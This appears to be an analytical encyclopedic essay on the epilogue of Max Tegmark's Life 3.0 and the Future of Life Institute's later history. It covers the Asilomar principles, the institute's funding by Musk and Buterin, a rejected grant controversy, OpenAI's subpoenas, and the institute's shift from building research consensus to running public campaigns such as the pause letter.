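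FLI has sometimes claimed too much. Its annual report lists a spring 2015 workshop on AI, ethics and society among the results of its Puerto Rico conference, letters and grants, but academics usually plan such workshops months ahead, so planning for this one probably began before the conference. The letter and the grant competition most likely sped up a change already under way and gave university researchers a respectable way to join in.

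### Asilomar

The second conference, held at Asilomar in January 2017, is Tegmark's main evidence of how far opinion had moved. Beforehand, FLI volunteer Lucas Perry read the many reports on AI from governments, companies and universities and extracted their recommendations. The team merged these into a list of principles, sent it to the participants for comments and revised it. At the conference, small groups rewrote individual principles. FLI then surveyed the attendees on each version and kept only the principles that at least 90% of them supported. Some got more than 97%, while others, including some of Tegmark's favourites, missed the threshold at the last minute.

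The 23 that remained are the Asilomar AI Principles. They cover research funding, privacy, shared prosperity and an arms race in autonomous weapons. The last five deal with longer-term issues such as superintelligence. According to the Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019), California's legislature later endorsed the principles.

The threshold measured agreement only among the people FLI had invited. Of the 37 people who led projects in the first grant round, 26 appear in the conference's group photograph, no doubt partly because FLI held a workshop for grant winners just before. A 90% rule also favours wording that few people can object to. Tegmark concedes that some principles sound like praise of motherhood, but he argues that others have "real teeth". For example, he says that anyone who calls research on existential risk from AI a total waste violates principle 21. But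 that principle requires only efforts "commensurate with their expected impact", so someone who expects no impact could sign it and do nothing.

The wording is better evidence than the percentages. In 2015 the strongest word the organisers used was "pitfalls", but two years later prominent AI researchers signed a text that mentions both superintelligence and existential risks. Tegmark, who organised both meetings, is sure that he couldn't have got those principles adopted in Puerto Rico.

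## How the story has been told and used

### The argument for mindful optimism

Tegmark ends the epilogue with two reasons for his new optimism. AI researchers had come together to work on the problem, and his experience with FLI had shown him that he could do something about it himself. Three years earlier, he had cried in London because a disturbing future seemed inevitable, but it no longer seemed so to him. He argues that if "even a ragtag bunch of unpaid volunteers" could make a difference, everyone working together could do far more.

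Tegmark calls his attitude mindful optimism, a phrase from economist Erik Brynjolfsson's talk at Asilomar. A mindful optimist expects good things only if people plan carefully and work hard for them, unlike someone who is unconditionally optimistic that the Sun will rise tomorrow. Planning needs a goal, so Tegmark wants people to picture futures they would like. When MIT students ask him for career advice, he asks where they see themselves in ten years, and he says he would criticize a student who could imagine only a cancer ward or a fatal bus accident. He thinks society plans about as badly, since most films and novels about the future are dystopian. Brynjolfsson also pointed out that people seldom give something up for a joint project, such as a marriage or a federation of states, unless they can imagine a greater gain.

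This is sensible advice for people who want roughly the same thing. It helps less when someone can gain by staying out, as an AI company might if its rivals slowed down.

The argument from the volunteers depends on the word "even", which implies that FLI's founders had less to work with than readers do, but they had much more. They included two professors used to awarding grants and a donor, Tallinn, and they could recruit Stephen Hawking for an op-ed. Without Musk's $10 million, FLI could still have held its conference and published its open letter, but it could hardly have run a grant programme of that size.

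The phrase "unpaid volunteers" is still accurate. The Future of Life Institute's *About us* also describes volunteers running the organisation at first, with Krakovna coordinating them. Some volunteers, such as those who took turns checking signatures in Boston and India, had none of the founders' advantages. Their work mattered because professors and donors had built an organisation for them to join.

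A more modest version of the argument holds up. One example of people changing the course of events is enough to refute the idea that nobody can, and FLI probably did help change how AI researchers regarded safety. The claim that this will change how AI affects the world needs further support. Tegmark also advises readers to do things quite unlike what the founders did: vote, talk to politicians, choose carefully what to buy and which news to read, and use a smartphone deliberately. He gives no example of such choices affecting AI.

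### Reviews and retellings

Reviewers said little about the epilogue itself. One exception was the reviewer for the geology blog Mountain Beltway, who in *Life 3.0, by Max Tegmark* called FLI's story a useful way to wrap up the book because it brings in Tegmark's own intellectual journey and ends more hopefully than it begins.

The physicist Brian Keating was less patient in *The dangerous allure of advanced AI* (Keating, 2018), a review for Physics Today. He complained of "a bit too much hagiography of Musk", too many plugs for funding FLI, and too many photographs and lists of people discussing AI. He was writing about the whole book, but his description fits the epilogue well. Tegmark writes there that Musk "radiated sincerity" and calls him tall, handsome and eloquent. The caption to the Asilomar group photograph lists more than a hundred people.

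In his Wall Street Journal review, *When Machines Run Amok*, Rose (2017) also objected to self-promotion, but on the book's website. He found Tegmark's invitation to debate the future noble "if a tad naive", until he saw how much promotional material surrounded the debate. But he accepted part of the epilogue's main claim. He wrote that more people now took the idea of a runaway superintelligence seriously, partly thanks to Tegmark, though many computer scientists still fiercely resisted it.

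People who retell the story often get the founders wrong. The Mountain Beltway reviewer calls Tegmark "the founder" of FLI. SuperSummary's study guide to the epilogue names Tegmark, Chita-Tegmark and Krakovna but leaves out Tallinn and Aguirre, though the epilogue has a photograph of all five celebrating. Omitting Tallinn's money and Aguirre's experience makes the group look more ragtag than it was.

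Accounts of FLI sometimes overstate Musk's role. One online encyclopedia counts him among its "board-level leadership", which makes him sound like a director, but he sat on the external advisory board. He can't have been a founder either, because Tegmark first contacted him in August 2014, more than two months after the founders had celebrated FLI's incorporation.

The conference took place in January 2015, but a reader could also easily misdate it to 2014, because Rose puts the founding in March of that year and the conference "soon after".

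### How FLI tells it now

FLI's own account now also gives Musk a smaller role. On an earlier version of its finances page, with figures for 2024, FLI wrote that Musk "funded the world's first academic grant program in AI safety". In the newer version, *Finances*, with figures for 2025, FLI wrote that he "provided seed funding" for it. The older wording was closer to the facts, since Musk paid for most of the programme. Open Philanthropy's assessment at the time also supports the claim that the programme was the first of its kind.

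In August 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* explained who funds FLI without mentioning Musk. It named Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, whose 2021 gift created FLI's endowment, and Tallinn, who as a board member is the one exception to FLI's rule that donors have no say in its decisions. Leaving Musk out is reasonable in an answer about current funding, but a reader who sees only the FAQ won't learn that he paid for the grants that made FLI well known.

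The FAQ keeps the epilogue's emphasis on mainstreaming, listing "the mainstreaming of the AI safety research field" among the results of FLI's events. FLI also denies there any affiliation with effective altruism or longtermism, the view that influencing the far future should be a leading moral priority. That may well be true of FLI as an organisation today, but people and money from effective altruism helped it grow. According to a profile on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, Open Philanthropy gave FLI $1.9 million.

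Buterin's gift was much larger. He donated tokens of Shiba Inu, a cryptocurrency whose price had risen sharply. According to CoinDesk's *Shiba Inu's shib created a $1 billion AI policy war chest*, he expected FLI to raise $10 million to $25 million from them, and FLI got roughly $500 million. *The little-known AI group that got $660 million* (Bordelon 2024), a Politico report, gives a higher figure in its title. The tokens may have been worth more when Buterin gave them than when FLI sold them. The epilogue mentions Buterin only in the caption to the Asilomar photograph, so he had met FLI's founders at least four years before he became their largest donor.

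FLI spent $17 million in 2024 and $46.2 million in 2025, mostly from this endowment. The 2025 figure is more than 460 times the yearly maximum that Tallinn promised in 2014. FLI calls itself the world's "oldest and largest AI think tank", and its spending gives some support to "largest". But $26.7 million of the 2025 total was grants to other organisations, and Bordelon counted only about two dozen employees in 2024. MIRI, which FLI recommends to readers in its introductory *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, is older than FLI.

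### The "Musk-funded" label

Journalists emphasized FLI's link with Musk while FLI was playing it down. On 13 January 2023, Expo, a Swedish magazine that investigates the far right, reported that FLI had promised $100,000 to a foundation connected with the online newspaper Nya Dagbladet. According to Expo, the newspaper had published antisemitic articles and Holocaust revisionism. Expo's headline described FLI as an "Elon Musk-funded nonprofit".

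Expo's main evidence was a letter of intent with Tegmark's signature, which the foundation had filed with a Swedish county administration when it applied to register. In mid-December Expo asked Tegmark why FLI had decided to pay. He replied that FLI had "not approved grants to any person or organization in Scandinavia". Expo then showed him the letter, and he stopped answering. Three days after the first inquiry, Aguirre wrote that FLI had paid nothing and didn't plan to. Later replies came from a law firm.

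FLI gave a fuller explanation in its *Statement on a controversial rejected grant proposal* (2023). It described a seven-step process, from receiving a proposal to paying the grant. The Swedish proposal had reached the fourth step in August 2022, when FLI told the applicant that it intended to make the grant. In November, during further checks in the fifth step, FLI found that the newspaper endorsed "ethnopluralism", a far-right doctrine of keeping ethnic groups apart, and turned the foundation down. FLI said its first checks had been inadequate and promised to ask for more information from organisations it didn't know. It also said that Tegmark's mother had died on 15 December, the day Expo first wrote.

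Both sides agree that no money changed hands. Only FLI's own word supports its claim that it had refused before any journalist called, but Expo reported no evidence against it. Tegmark's first denial is harder to defend. It was accurate only in that FLI had never issued a contract, and he could have disclosed that he had signed a letter promising support. His brother, the journalist Per Shapiro, had written for the newspaper, which naturally raised the question of favouritism. FLI answered that the newspaper had never paid Shapiro and that the proposal contained no money for him.

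In a reply on the EA Forum, Tegmark called the reference to Musk in Expo's headline "unfair and misleading". He wrote that Musk was only one of many prominent supporters and played no role in choosing grants. Vice nevertheless followed with a headline about an "Elon Musk-Backed Non-Profit". Tegmark had a point, since neither report tied Musk to the decision, but Musk's connection to FLI was real. He was an adviser, his foundation had recently given FLI $4 million, and FLI had relied on his fame in 2015, when he announced both the open letter and the grants on Twitter.

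The label reached a much larger audience two months later, in March 2023, when FLI published an open letter calling for a pause in AI development and Musk signed it. A Reuters report, reprinted by Kitco as *Elon Musk and others urge AI pause, citing 'risks to society'* (2023), described FLI as "primarily funded by the Musk Foundation", citing the European Union's transparency register. Organisations fill in their own entries in this register, so the mistake may well have come from FLI's own entry. The German broadcaster DW repeated the description. *AI Researchers, Executives Call for Pause on Training New Systems* (Hendrix, 2023) used the safer phrase "funded and advised by Elon Musk".

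Reuters soon corrected Coulter (2023), *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, to say that the Musk Foundation is "a major, not the primary donor". Even "major" overstated its share by then. The only later gift these reports identify is the $4 million the foundation sent in 2021, and Buterin's donation that year was more than a hundred times larger. Together with the original pledge, Musk's contributions come to at most $14 million, unless he made other, unreported gifts. Journalists had some excuse, because the size of FLI's fortune was still "previously unreported" when Bordelon wrote about it a year later.

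### OpenAI's subpoena

Musk's old connection with FLI became legally important because of OpenAI. Tegmark had counted OpenAI's launch among the successes in the epilogue, but Musk, a co-founder, later left and sued the company for abandoning its nonprofit mission.

During the lawsuit, OpenAI's lawyers served subpoenas for documents or testimony on at least seven nonprofits that had criticised the company, including FLI, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). OpenAI suggested that the groups had some connection with Musk.

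The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* gives both sides' explanations. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company was looking for conflicts of interest or ties to competitors, and pointed out that Encode, one of the nonprofits, had taken Musk's side early in the case. Nathan Calvin of Encode called the subpoenas intimidation. He said that OpenAI had asked for his communications with California lawmakers about an AI transparency law, and that Musk did not fund Encode and had never spoken to it. Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project, another recipient, said he would gladly have answered a simple question about Musk's money. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great", though he also thought Musk was out to get the company.

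OpenAI had a better reason to ask FLI about Musk than to ask Encode or The Midas Project, because he had given FLI money. But his known gifts were years old and already public. A search for hidden funding also wouldn't explain why OpenAI wanted other groups' messages to lawmakers and journalists.

Musk lost his lawsuit against OpenAI in May 2026. Tabios (2026) reports in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* that the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late, and that the judge then dismissed the case. Because the jury decided on timing, its verdict doesn't settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission and has no bearing on who funded the company's critics.

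### From quiet consensus to public campaigns

By then FLI and the leading AI companies were on opposite sides of a political fight, which would have been hard to predict from the epilogue. In Puerto Rico, FLI wanted developers to trust it, so it kept journalists out and circulated a letter mild enough for almost everyone to sign. In its introduction to the benefits and risks of AI, FLI described a race between the power of technology and the wisdom to manage it. The best way to win, it wrote, was "not to impede the former, but to accelerate the latter" by supporting safety research.

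The pause letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, for at least six months, something FLI had once advised against. It also called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Russell signed, as did some researchers at DeepMind, but the leading companies carried on.

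The letter also drew criticism of a kind the founders had hardly faced in 2015. Four AI experts whose research FLI had cited expressed concern about it. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, who had led work on ethical AI at Google, said the letter took many questionable ideas for granted and that ignoring harms already under way was a privilege. FLI now gives such harms much more weight in its FAQ, including addiction and psychological damage to children.

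The pause letter's warning of "a profound change in the history of life on Earth" came from principle 20 of the Asilomar principles, under which people should plan for advanced AI with "commensurate care and resources". FLI now argued that companies weren't doing so, and used a previously uncontroversial principle to justify a pause.

FLI's demands then became stronger and its allies more varied. In October 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Frank Wilczek, who had suggested the 2014 op-ed, signed the statement, as did Prince Harry and the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon. The Pro-Human Declaration, which followed in March 2026, called for compulsory safety tests and criminal liability for executives responsible for catastrophic harm. Its backers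 included the American Federation of Teachers and a congress of Christian leaders, and more than a million people had signed it by September.

FLI now needed voters and politicians to overrule AI companies, whereas in 2015 it had needed AI researchers to agree with one another. It therefore spent $5.8 million on media and outreach in 2025, about three times as much as in 2024.

Six months after the pause letter, Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that he had never expected it to stop the companies, and that their executives had kept going because they were locked in a "race to the bottom". His explanation of the companies' behaviour also helps to explain FLI's. If a company that slows down alone just loses ground, persuading its researchers that safety matters won't be enough, and somebody has to restrain all the companies at once.

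Tegmark had already warned in the epilogue that teams racing to build advanced AI would feel more pressure to cut corners than to cooperate. At the time he hoped that a more harmonious society would ease the pressure, and he has since changed this remedy more than his view of the danger.

Buterin's account emphasizes money more. According to CoinDesk, he has said that after selling his tokens, FLI turned to large-scale political and cultural action to counter the AI industry's lobbying, and he regrets that his gift paid for this. He fears that such campaigns could have authoritarian results. FLI says on its finances page that the gift was unconditional and protects its independence, which evidently includes independence from Buterin. His money clearly paid for the larger campaigns, but FLI could probably have published the pause letter without it, since an open letter costs little, as FLI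 had shown in 2015.
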